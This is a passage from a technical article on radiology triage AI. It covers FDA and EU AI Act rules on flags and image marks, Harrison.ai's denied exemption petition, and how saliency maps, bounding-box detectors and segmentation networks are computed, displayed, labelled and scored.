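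Aidoc tested the 2025 version on 498 scans from six US sites, and three radiologists decided which scans showed an embolism. The software had a sensitivity of 91.7% and a specificity of 91.4%, and took 40 seconds on average to send a notification. About half the test scans showed an embolism, but the summary gives a positive predictive value of only 22.2%, meaning that nearly four in five notifications would be wrong. This value fits a prevalence of about 2.6%, which is more realistic for emboli that nobody was looking for.

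Aidoc offers other thresholds, the strictest of which has a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.1%. At the same prevalence, about 37% of its flags would be correct. A department that cannot show its radiologists where a suspected clot is could use this threshold to reduce the number of false flags they have to check, but the software would miss 13% of emboli instead of 8%.

Harrison.ai, an Australian company, sells a triage product called Annalise Enterprise. The version described in the file from the FDA (2026) flags brain CTs with a suspected acute infarct, an area of brain tissue that has recently died because its blood supply was cut off. Its output applies to the whole study and is not intended to direct attention to part of the image. According to the summary, the software never lowers a study's existing priority, but other studies can still move ahead of it, as with the FDA's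 second limit.

### The case for and against unmarked flags

The argument for the restriction is that manufacturers should measure how marks on a scan affect diagnosis before their triage products show them. A radiologist who sees a box at the top of the left lung will probably look there first. The box may help them make a correct diagnosis, but it may also lead them to accept a false finding or pay less attention to the rest of the scan. Aidoc tested its software alone, so its test could not have revealed any of these effects. The restriction also keeps radiologists from being shown unfaithful heat maps that they can't check.

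The argument against restricting what the software may show is that the radiologist receives a flag with no visible reason. To reject a false flag from BriefCase-Triage, the radiologist has to search the arteries of both lungs for a clot that isn't there. Radiologists have to read the whole scan anyway, so the flag adds only the time they spend looking again after finding nothing. The more serious danger is that the radiologist overlooks a real finding, as probably happened with four flagged scans in the Geisinger trial.

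A flag without a mark on the image can also influence the diagnosis, because a notification of a suspected infarct primes the radiologist to look for one. Manufacturers do not have to test for this effect under the triage class either. A flag and a diagnostic aid therefore differ in degree, although a mark is more specific and probably more persuasive.

The separate classes may also make the marks less informative, because a hospital that wants both a flag and a box may buy two products, and the box would then come from a network that had no part in setting the priority. A manufacturer could avoid this by getting the same network cleared in both classes, but it would have to produce evidence for each.

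The evidence argument justifies testing marks on the image with readers before the software displays them. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a probability or how often similar flags have been right, because neither points to a place in the image.

### Harrison.ai's petition

The dispute over how much evidence to require became public in 2025. Before selling a product in any of the four classes, a manufacturer normally submits a premarket notification, known as a 510(k). It must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. On October 22, 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA for a partial exemption from this requirement.

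Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2025), a company that had obtained one clearance could sell further products without a new 510(k). For a new triage product, the earlier clearance would have to be for triage software. For a new product in one of the other three classes, a clearance in any of those three would be enough. The company would also have to monitor its products after sale, disclose information about them and train users. The proposal did not change the definition of triage software, so exempt triage products still could not have marked images.

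AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that the petition argued the requirements for detection, diagnosis and combined software were already largely aligned. Harrison.ai says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. Harrison.ai is an interested party, and having fewer products on the market is only one possible reason for the low US figure.

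The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, neither endorsed nor opposed the petition. It passed on its members' concerns that one clearance does not show competence with other body areas or types of scan, and that the work of checking products would shift to hospitals, which receive no payment for it. If the FDA granted the exemption, the college wanted the agency to require earlier clearance for a similar product, participation in a national monitoring registry, and a public "model card" for each exempt product. It wanted the cards because exempt products would no longer have 510(k) summaries, which are the main public source on what cleared products do, including what they display.

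The college argued that reader studies may matter less if only clinicians qualified to read the images unaided can use a product, and that the FDA could then rely on tests of the software alone. For software that marks images, this assumes that a qualified reader will recognise and ignore a misleading mark. Expertise alone does not establish that, but reader experiments can test it.

The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. Had it not responded within 180 days of receiving the petition, the law would have treated the exemption as granted. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports several reasons:

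- An earlier clearance does not show that a manufacturer is proficient in developing the next product, because data collection, reference standards and clinical workflow differ from one use to another.
- Detection and diagnosis software need different tests, so experience with one does not carry over to the other.
- Manufacturers would have judged the risks of their own products, and the FDA would have had no mechanism for evaluating their monitoring plans.
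- Radiologists cannot be relied on to notice when a product's performance changes.

The last reason concerns a legal factor the FDA considers before granting an exemption, which is whether users will readily detect changes that affect safety before those changes cause harm. The petition argued that radiologists would, because they look at the images themselves. The FDA replied that the patient's true condition is often unknown when the software's output affects the diagnosis. For example, it may take a biopsy to find out whether a suspicious area on a screening mammogram is cancer. A box on the mammogram would not help, because it shows which area the software flagged but not whether that area is cancer. The FDA's argument is weaker for a large haemorrhage, which a radiologist can confirm on the scan.

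Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance and the limits of monitoring after sale. Al-Faruque's *This Week at FDA* (2026) reports that the agency also argued it had no legal power to grant the exemption. It instead recommended predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers get approval in advance for specified future updates.

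The FDA and Harrison.ai draw opposite conclusions from one of the letter's figures. The FDA had put on hold every submission for the products cleared under one product code over several years, and the reasons always included problems with performance tests or results. The FDA took this as evidence that even experienced manufacturers need review. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai takes it as a sign that the requirements need another look, and supports using tests of the software alone as the main evidence. The figure doesn't show who is right, because either strict requirements or poor submissions would produce it. It would help to know how many of the holds uncovered a problem that could have harmed patients.

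### The European AI Act

Two EU laws apply to imaging software. The Medical Device Regulation, already in force, requires most software that informs a diagnosis to be assessed by an independent organisation, called a notified body, before sale. It has no separate class for triage software and no equivalent of the US limit on marks, so a manufacturer can combine a flag and a heat map in one product if its evidence supports that use.

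The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. AI software that is a medical device counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, which covers most triage software. Three articles matter for explanations:

- Article 13 requires manufacturers to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give its accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that helps explain the output.
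- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when it is wrong.
- Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

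Neither the AI Act nor the US regulations require a particular form of explanation. A heat map, a reason line, a named finding or clear instructions might each help a manufacturer comply with Article 13 of the AI Act. A heat map that misleads radiologists about the cause of a flag would make the output harder to interpret and could count against the manufacturer.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices, so it applies to most imaging software.

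The earlier date applies to a list of sensitive uses that includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The phrase probably refers to software that sorts patients, but a manufacturer whose product prioritises emergency scans should check whether it is covered. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the listed uses. The hospital would have to explain the software's role in the decision to the patient, and a heat map does not describe that role.

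These duties may change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. If the EU adopts the proposal, the duties in Articles 13 and 14 would apply to imaging software only through later rules under medical device law.

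## How saliency maps are computed

Developers who want to explain a classifier's output usually try a saliency map first. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes saliency maps as the most widely used method of explanation in radiology. They are popular partly because they need only the trained classifier and the image, with no extra training data such as outlines of abnormalities. Most triage classifiers, like Geisinger's, learn from case-level labels (one for the whole scan) taken from old radiology reports. Yao, Prosky and colleagues (2018) point out in *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* that these reports don't contain outlines. Experts would have to draw them by hand, which is slow and expensive.

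In the formulas below, S is the classifier's score for one finding, and p is the probability that the network calculates from S in its last step.

### Plain gradients

A gradient measures how strongly an output responds to a small change in an input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a classifier's score:

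M(i,j) = |∂S/∂I(i,j)|

Here I(i,j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, ∂S/∂I(i,j) is the change in S per unit of brightness, and M(i,j) is the value of the map at that pixel. The vertical bars remove the sign, so the map shows 0.3 whether brightening a pixel by one unit raises S by 0.3 or lowers it by 0.3.

The software runs the image through the network once to compute S, then works backwards through the layers once to compute the gradient for every pixel. This is fast, but it requires access to the network's internal weights, which the manufacturer has but a hospital normally does not.

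Simonyan and colleagues approximate the network as a weighted sum of pixels. This works well only for images very similar to the one at hand, so the method is limited to small changes. A radiologist would rather know how the score would change if the pocket of air beside the lung were absent, which is a large change.

### Grad-CAM

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, takes its gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters respond to edges and corners, while those in the last convolutional layer respond to larger structures. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each feature map in that last layer by its average effect on the score, then add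 the maps together:

wₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i,j), summed over all cells (i,j)

L(i,j) = max(0, Σ wₖ × Aₖ(i,j)), summed over all feature maps k

In cell (i,j), Aₖ(i,j) is the value of feature map k and L(i,j) is the value of the resulting heat map. Z is the number of cells in each map, and wₖ is the weight of feature map k. Taking the maximum with 0 replaces negative values with zero.

Suppose a network for collapsed lung has two feature maps, each with two by two cells. The first responds to dark areas without lung markings. The second responds to blood vessels that reach the chest wall, which suggest that the lung has not collapsed. Their weights are 0.5 and −1.

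| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The heat map has one bright cell, at the top left. It doesn't show the evidence against a collapsed lung, because the two cells on the right now have the same value as the empty cell at the bottom left. The weighted sums add up to −2, so the evidence in this layer is on balance against the finding, but a reviewer would see only the evidence in favour. The deleted evidence may be more useful to someone deciding whether a flag is false.

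Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture. In their test on photographs, the method put the object in the wrong place in 60% of images with this step and 75% without it. This makes sense for a photograph of a dog and a cat, where evidence for the cat counts against the dog. In triage, though, the alternative to a finding is often a normal image, and a reviewer would want to check the signs of normal anatomy. Reversing the sign of the gradients produces a second map, which shows the evidence against the finding. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 1, and both cells on the right have a value of 2. A product could show both maps with almost no extra computation.

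Averaging the gradients loses information too. The weight of 0.5 could come from gradients of 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the four cells, or from 0, 2, 0 and 0. In the second case, a small change in the top left cell would not affect the score, yet the heat map would still show that cell as the brightest. Grad-CAM can therefore highlight a place where the network detected a pattern but did not use it.

Grad-CAM needs access to one layer's feature maps and gradients. It takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it works on existing convolutional networks without retraining.

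### Occlusion

Occlusion makes the large change that plain gradients leave out. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian dog, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". The formula is a subtraction:

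H(r) = p(x) − p(x with region r covered)

A region's importance is how much the model's predicted probability drops when that region of the image is covered. If covering the top of the left lung lowers the probability of a collapsed lung from 0.60 to 0.15, that region scores 0.45. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) divides the drop by the original probability, which would make the score 0.75.

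This method needs no access to the network's structure, weights or gradients, as *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes. A hospital could in principle run it on a purchased product that accepts altered images and returns a probability. With a US triage product that returns only a flag, the hospital would learn much less, namely which squares make the flag disappear.

This method is slow because every position of the square requires a new pass through the network. Covering a Geisinger head CT one 32-pixel square at a time, with 64 squares in each of the 24 slices, would take 1,536 passes for each of the four networks. At a tenth of a second per pass, each network would need more than two and a half minutes. Triage software could still reorder the list immediately and compute the map while the case waits.

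The result also depends on the size of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. A small square can miss a large abnormality, because enough of it remains visible for the score to stay high. The score can also stay high if a scan shows two haemorrhages and the square covers only one.

The value used to fill the covered area also affects the score. *Development of a Prognostic AI-Monitor for Metastatic Urothelial Cancer Patients Receiving Immunotherapy* set the covered part of each CT scan to zero. On a chest X-ray, where air looks black, a black square over the lung could resemble a collapsed lung and raise the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) object more generally, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, that an altered image can look unnatural, and the score may drop simply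 because the network was not trained on similar images.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients because a gradient can be zero even for an input that determines the output. In their example, a function's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient method attributes no importance to the input, although the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

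The solution is to start from a baseline image that contains no signal, change it gradually into the real image, and collect the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

IGᵢ is the credit for pixel i, F is the network's output, x is the image, and b is the baseline, usually a black image. The number t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). In the one-input example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which is the full change in the output.

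The credits of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness. If the baseline scores 0.02 and the image 0.60, the credits sum to 0.58. The software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the total with F(x) − F(b) and add steps if the two disagree. This check confirms that the arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how features interact or how the network used them.

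Flat outputs matter in triage because they occur at high probabilities. Many networks calculate p from S with a sigmoid curve, whose slope is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at a probability of 0.50 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so gradients of p are roughly 25 times weaker for a near-certain finding than for a doubtful one. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) found that Grad-CAM maps turned almost blank when the network's output approached 1. Selvaraju and colleagues avoid this last curve by using gradients of S, although earlier layers can also flatten.

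A black baseline is a problem on X-rays because a pixel that is already black has xᵢ − bᵢ = 0 and gets no credit, however the network uses it. The pocket of air in a collapsed lung is nearly black, so the method would give most of the credit to the brighter structures around it. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. They found positive credit at the edges of lesions and negative credit inside them, and concluded that the network relied on the lesions' boundaries.

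### Attention maps for transformers

Many newer classifiers are transformers, which divide the image into square patches and repeatedly mix information between them. At each layer, an attention matrix records how much each patch draws on every other patch. A layer has several such matrices, called heads. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* combines them into one map with a method called transformer multi-modal explainability:

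Rₗ = identity + average over heads of max(0, Gₗ × Aₗ)

Aₗ is the attention matrix of one head in layer l, and Gₗ holds the gradients of the chosen finding's score with respect to the entries of Aₗ. The software multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, sets negative products to zero and averages the results across heads. It then adds an identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each layer also passes its input on unchanged. This gives one matrix Rₗ per layer, and the software multiplies these matrices together. In the product, the row for the network's classification output has one value per patch, and these values form the heat map.

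Unlike raw attention, the map is specific to one finding because it uses gradients. It combines many layers, whereas Grad-CAM uses only one, and the study suggests that this makes it more robust. This method also omits evidence against the finding, because it discards negative products. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn against treating attention as a complete account of a network, since information can travel by other routes. They were writing about an older kind of language model, but transformers also process each patch in steps that the attention matrices don't record.

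The table compares the five methods. The last column assumes an image 224 pixels wide.

| Method | Access needed | Computation per image | Smallest unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Gradients at the pixels | One forward and one backward pass | 1 pixel |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients at one layer | One forward and a partial backward pass | One cell, often 16 or 32 pixels wide |
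| Occlusion | Scores only | One forward pass per position | Roughly the width of the square |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients at the pixels | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | 1 pixel |
| Attention maps | Attention matrices and their gradients at all layers | One forward and one backward pass | One patch, often 16 pixels wide |

### The resolution limit

Convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it. A common design halves the width and height five times, so a 224 by 224 pixel image ends as feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, each corresponding to 32 by 32 pixels of the image. A Grad-CAM map from the final convolutional layer therefore cannot locate anything more precisely than one cell.

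If the X-ray covers 35 cm of the patient, each cell is 5 cm wide. A thin pneumothorax might be a rim of air 1 cm wide and 10 cm long, or about 6 by 64 pixels. Suppose the rim fits within two cells and the map highlights only those two. The rim covers 384 pixels and the cells 2,048, so the IoU is only 0.19, which is the highest the map could score. A reviewer would see a patch that includes the rim, several ribs and much normal lung. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed the same limit in photographs, where a 14 by 14 map missed the thin frames of bicycles.

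Each way of getting finer detail has a drawback. Methods that work on pixels avoid the grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the resulting maps looked nearly identical whichever object they were meant to explain. In software that detects ten findings, the map for a nodule might look much like the map for a collapsed lung. Running Grad-CAM on an earlier layer gives smaller cells, but that layer's filters respond to simpler patterns, and the maps locate objects less well.

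Yao and colleagues instead built a chest X-ray classifier that combines late feature maps with more detailed early ones. One version produces a map of 64 by 64 cells and can be trained without drawn outlines. The classifier computes its score from the map, so the map is not an approximation made afterwards. However, developers can't add this design to a finished product.

A larger input also makes the map finer. With 1,024 pixels, the same five halvings give a map of 32 by 32 cells, each about 1.1 cm wide, but require about 21 times the computation. The larger input may also improve the classifier. The attention-map study used X-rays shrunk to 224 pixels and acknowledges that this could make a subtle pneumothorax undetectable, in which case no saliency method could recover it.

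### Display choices

The raw output of every method is a grid of numbers, and the software has to turn it into colours. The usual first step stretches each map to fill the range from 0 to 1. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) gives the formula:

V(i,j) = (L(i,j) − min L) / (max L − min L)

V(i,j) is the value on screen, and min L and max L are the lowest and highest values in that image's map. Suppose one X-ray has raw values of 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, and another has 0.04, 0.01, 0.005 and 0. The second response is 20 times weaker, but both maps become 1, 0.25, 0.125 and 0, so they look the same. A radiologist working down a list of flagged cases would see a bright red spot on each image, however weak the response.

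Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem with images of diseased barley grains in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*. They recommend one scale for a whole set of images, and set its upper end at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels don't determine it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also argues that maps from different images are comparable only on a fixed range. On a shared scale from 0 to 0.80, the map for the weaker X-ray in the example, which peaks at 0.05, would look almost blank. But a shared scale can also mislead if gradients fade at high probabilities, because the most certain cases could then get the faintest maps. Developers should check for this before adopting a shared scale.

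Extreme values can also distort a single map. When the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, raw values of 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 0.5 and 1. If one corner of the image has a value of −10, the same three values become 0.83, 0.92 and 1, and nearly the whole image is highlighted.

A cut-off hides everything below a chosen value. *More than just a heatmap* uses 0.5 after stretching as its default, while Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the maximum to draw boxes around objects. No single value suits every image. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) searched for the cut-off that best matched each brain tumour's true outline. The best cut-off ranged from the 71st percentile, which highlights 29% of the image, to the 96th, which highlights 4%. This search can't be done on a new scan because it needs the true outline.

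Software usually enlarges a small map by blending neighbouring cells, which hides the coarse grid and turns a few square blocks into a rounded blob that seems to follow the anatomy. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes heat maps of 14 by 14 pixels stretched over X-rays of about 2,000 by 2,000, so each original value covers a square roughly 143 pixels wide. *Weakly supervised segmentation models as explainable radiological classifiers for lung tumour detection* enlarged its maps without blending. The visible blocks are uglier but give a better idea of how precise the map is.

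The meaning of a colour varies between saliency maps. In the common "jet" scale, red marks the most important regions, green intermediate ones and blue the least important. In the mammography experiment *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, green meant that the AI expected no malignant tissue. Sundararajan and colleagues used green for evidence in favour and red for evidence against. According to *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), the jet scale can also draw the eye to unimportant regions because it colours them too. In *Colour map displays* (2025), deSouza, Fuderer and colleagues observe that radiologists increasingly use colour maps of measured quantities. Radiologists may therefore read a heat map as a measurement too. The display needs at least a legend.

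If the method kept negative values, the choice of colours also determines how they appear. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) displays maps either with one colour for positive importance and another for negative, or as absolute values in a single colour. Absolute values make evidence against a finding look like evidence for it, which is arguably worse than deleting the negative values, as Grad-CAM does.

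The way a saliency map is drawn affects how people judge it. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023), 90 people without medical training viewed Grad-CAM maps of objects in photographs, drawn as plain masks, contour lines or heat maps. For each photograph, they saw nine versions with different cut-offs or colour ranges and selected those that captured the object well. When a map overlapped the object fairly well, people accepted more versions of the heat map and the contours than of the mask. They also tolerated maps that covered too much more than those that covered too little. A designer could therefore get more people to accept a map by lowering the cut-off, without changing the model. Radiologists may be stricter, since they know what the abnormality should look like.

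*MSK-LLaVA* (2026), a system that drafts reports on X-rays of bones and joints, displays saliency maps in the jet colour scale and makes them more opaque as the predicted probability of a fracture rises. Below 0.50 the map disappears, and readers can also switch it off. This prevents an improbable fracture from getting a vivid red spot. In triage software with a threshold of 0.30, however, the same cutoff would leave flagged cases between 0.30 and 0.50 without a map. The maps came from an earlier fracture classifier that the developers had used as a starting point for the system's image encoder, so they may not show what influenced the report beside them.

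## Bounding boxes and segmentation, their production and cost

Unlike saliency maps, boxes and segmentations usually come from networks trained on images in which experts marked each abnormality by hand. Marking the images is expensive, but the network's boxes and outlines are sharper than saliency maps, and in some designs they determine the case's place in the worklist.

### How a detector produces boxes

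A detector is a network that outputs rectangles, each with the name of a suspected finding and a confidence between 0 and 1. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, trained a detector called YOLOv8x to find three kinds of diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. Detectors of this type work in four steps:

1. The network lays grids of cells over the image and proposes a candidate box at every cell. For a square image 1,280 pixels wide, the input size that Kim and colleagues used, this gives 33,600 candidates.
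2. The network gives each candidate a score for each kind of finding.
3. The software removes duplicates, because neighbouring cells often propose nearly the same box. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any other box for the same finding whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats this with the next highest score.
4. The software deletes boxes below a confidence threshold and displays the rest.

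Suppose the software finds three candidate boxes for a collapsed lung on one X-ray. Two are at the top of the left lung, with scores of 0.82 and 0.74. Each is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and one is 10 pixels to the right of the other. They share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. With an IoU limit of 0.5, the software deletes the box that scored 0.74. The third candidate, at the base of the right lung, overlaps neither but scores only 0.35, so a score threshold of 0.5 removes it. The radiologist sees one box and cannot tell that there was a weaker candidate in the other lung.

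Duplicate removal can also delete a real finding. If two small haemorrhages lie side by side and their boxes overlap by more than the limit, only one box remains.

To train a detector, experts must draw a box around every abnormality in every training image, because the network learns to treat anything without a box as normal. Kim and colleagues trained their detector on a growing set of photographs. With 431 of them, the best version found 41% of the lesions, and 55% of its boxes were correct, so a few hundred images were not enough for lesions this small.

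### How a segmentation network classifies pixels

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, or to every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent) in a CT or MRI scan. Many medical segmentation networks use a design called U-Net. The first half shrinks the image step by step to recognise large structures, as a classifier does. The second half enlarges the result to the original size, using links from the first half to recover fine detail. The network's outlines can therefore follow individual pixels, whereas a Grad-CAM map is limited to coarse cells.

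In the last step, the network calculates a probability for each class at each pixel, and the software usually picks the most probable class. A pixel with probabilities of 0.62 for blood, 0.30 for normal brain and 0.08 for bone is labelled as blood. If blood is the only class, the software instead labels pixels whose probability reaches a set threshold. Liu, Nesvold and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model*, describe haemorrhages that their software missed because of this threshold. The network had picked out the right regions, but their probabilities were below 0.5, so no outline appeared.

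Small abnormalities make training difficult because a network can score well without detecting them. If a haemorrhage fills 1% of a scan, a network that labels every voxel normal is correct for 99% of voxels. Nawabi, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-institutional automated multilabel segmentation for acute intracerebral hemorrhage*, therefore combined a voxel-by-voxel penalty with one based on the Dice score, which is zero for a network that labels no blood. Their network reached a Dice score of 0.91 for bleeding within the brain tissue.

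A Dice score of about 0.9 is close to the practical limit for some abnormalities, because experts don't draw identical outlines. In *Automated segmentation of brain metastases with deep learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024), two experts independently outlined the same tumours, with a median Dice score of 0.90 between their outlines. The network scored 0.91 against the outlines the experts then agreed on.

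### What the labels cost

Case labels taken from old reports are the cheapest. Boxes and outlines take experts' time, and Kim and colleagues point out that studies of medical imaging rarely report how much. The available measurements come from very different tasks:

- Pan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Annotation Level on Multisequence MRI Models*, timed a radiologist who marked liver tumours in 50 patients, once with an outline and once with a three-dimensional box.
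- *EAUWSeg* (2025) timed a dermatologist on 20 images of skin lesions, comparing exact outlines with rough polygons.
- Nawabi and colleagues timed outlines of bleeding and of the swelling around it on head CTs.
- Luo and colleagues timed ten radiologists who outlined brain metastases, which are tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body.
- *Developing Clinical Artificial Intelligence for Obstetric Ultrasound to Improve Access* gives a typical time for drawing boxes on ultrasound video.
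- *PathNarratives* gives a time for coarse labels on microscope slides, which is the nearest medical figure to a case label.
- *Budget-aware Semi-Supervised Semantic and Instance Segmentation* (2019) collects times for everyday photographs, which serve as a comparison.

| Images | Case label or coarse label | Box | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver tumours, MRI | – | 1.52 minutes per scan | 3.24 minutes per scan |
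| Skin lesions | – | 10 seconds (rough polygon) | 55 seconds |
| Bleeding and swelling, head CT | – | – | 18 minutes per scan |
| Brain metastases, MRI | – | – | 140 seconds per tumour |
| Obstetric ultrasound | – | 40 minutes per clip of 20 to 30 seconds | – |
| Microscope slides | Tens of seconds | – | – |
| Everyday photographs | 1 second per class | 7 seconds | 79 seconds |

*Medical image segmentation with imperfect 3D bounding boxes* (2021) cites an earlier estimate that an outline takes about eight times as long as a box and 78 times as long as a case label. The 78-fold ratio is almost the same as the one for everyday photographs, so it may not apply to medical images. For liver tumours, an outline took only about twice as long as a box. A box in a three-dimensional scan is slow to draw because the radiologist has to check the tumour's extent on every slice.

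At 18 minutes per scan, outlining the 775 head CTs in Nawabi and colleagues' training set would take about 233 hours, or almost six 40-hour weeks. One way to reduce this work is to outline only some of the slices in each scan. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) had experts outline about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 retinal scans. This took about as much work as outlining 21 complete scans, but covered a much greater variety of patients and diseases.

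Software can also draw the first version. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, this cut the median time per tumour from 140 to 75 seconds and raised the radiologists' median Dice score from 0.87 to 0.92. Kim and colleagues found no significant time saving when two ophthalmologists corrected boxes that software had already drawn. The ophthalmologists did mark significantly more lesions with its help, mostly microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels). Some of these may have been false suggestions that they accepted, and such labels would train the next version of the software to repeat its mistakes.

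Segmentation networks can also learn from boxes alone, but *Medical image segmentation with imperfect 3D bounding boxes* shows that existing methods have trouble when the boxes are loose. Three-dimensional boxes are often loose because a box that fits a round tumour tightly at its widest slice is far too big for the slices near the top and bottom.

More detailed labels don't necessarily make a better classifier. Pan and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a liver tumour had invaded small blood vessels. At two outside hospitals, the AUC was 0.77 with outlines, 0.76 with boxes and 0.61 with neither. However, Pan and colleagues also used the boxes and outlines to crop each image to the tumour, so someone would have to mark the tumour on every new scan, whereas triage software has to work before anyone has looked at the scan.

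### A perfect box with an IoU of 0.15

Suppose a collapsed lung appears on an X-ray as a crescent of air covering 600 pixels, and the smallest box that contains it covers 4,000. The shared area is 600 pixels and the total area is 4,000, so the IoU is 600/4,000, or 0.15, even though no box could fit the crescent more tightly. The other 3,400 pixels in the box are normal tissue.

A worse box can even get a higher score. A box of 1,000 pixels around the thickest part of the crescent might contain half of it. The overlap is then 300 pixels and the combined area is 1,300, so the IoU is 0.23. Anyone choosing a detector by IoU would prefer the one that drew this box, even though it misses half of the abnormality.

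The problem comes from comparing a box with an outline. If an expert draws a tight box around the same crescent, the detector's box matches it with an IoU of 1.0. The effect depends on shape. A circular nodule, for example, fills 79% of its tightest box. Scoring boxes against outlines therefore makes a detector look poor at finding collapsed lungs and good at finding nodules, even if it places every box perfectly.

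Segmentations of thin shapes have a milder version of this problem. A strip of air 6 pixels wide and 100 long also covers 600 pixels. If the network's outline is one pixel too narrow on each long side, the IoU is 0.67. The same one-pixel error all the way around a circular lesion of 600 pixels gives an IoU of 0.86.

A box with an IoU of 0.15 can still show a radiologist where to look, but it is useless for measuring the collapse because its area is almost seven times that of the crescent.

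### A separate network for the mark

Many developers have a classifier trained on tens of thousands of case labels, but outlines for only a few hundred scans. The easiest way to add a mark is to leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network on the outlines.

The two networks will sometimes disagree. Suppose 100 scans show a haemorrhage. The classifier detects it in 90, the segmentation network detects it in 88, and both detect it in 84.

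| | Segmentation network finds blood | Segmentation network finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the scan | 84: flag and outline | 6: flag without an outline |
| Classifier does not flag the scan | 4: outline on a routine case | 6: neither |

In six scans, the software flags the case but outlines nothing, and all six patients have a haemorrhage. A radiologist who sees no outline could easily take the flag for a false alarm, so a message such as "Flagged, but no region located" would be less misleading than an unmarked image. In another four scans, the software outlines blood but leaves the case in the routine list. Moving up a case when either network finds something would catch 94 of the 100 haemorrhages, but would also raise more false alarms.

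The table leaves out disagreements about location. The classifier may respond to a faint haemorrhage while the second network outlines a harmless calcification. On screen this looks like agreement, and a radiologist who recognises the calcification may dismiss a correct flag.

Running the networks in sequence avoids some of these problems. In Luo and colleagues' system for planning radiotherapy, a detector first finds the tumours and a segmentation network then outlines each one. If triage software used such a detector's confidence as the priority score, each outline would at least correspond to a detection that could affect the priority.

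### One network for the mark and the priority

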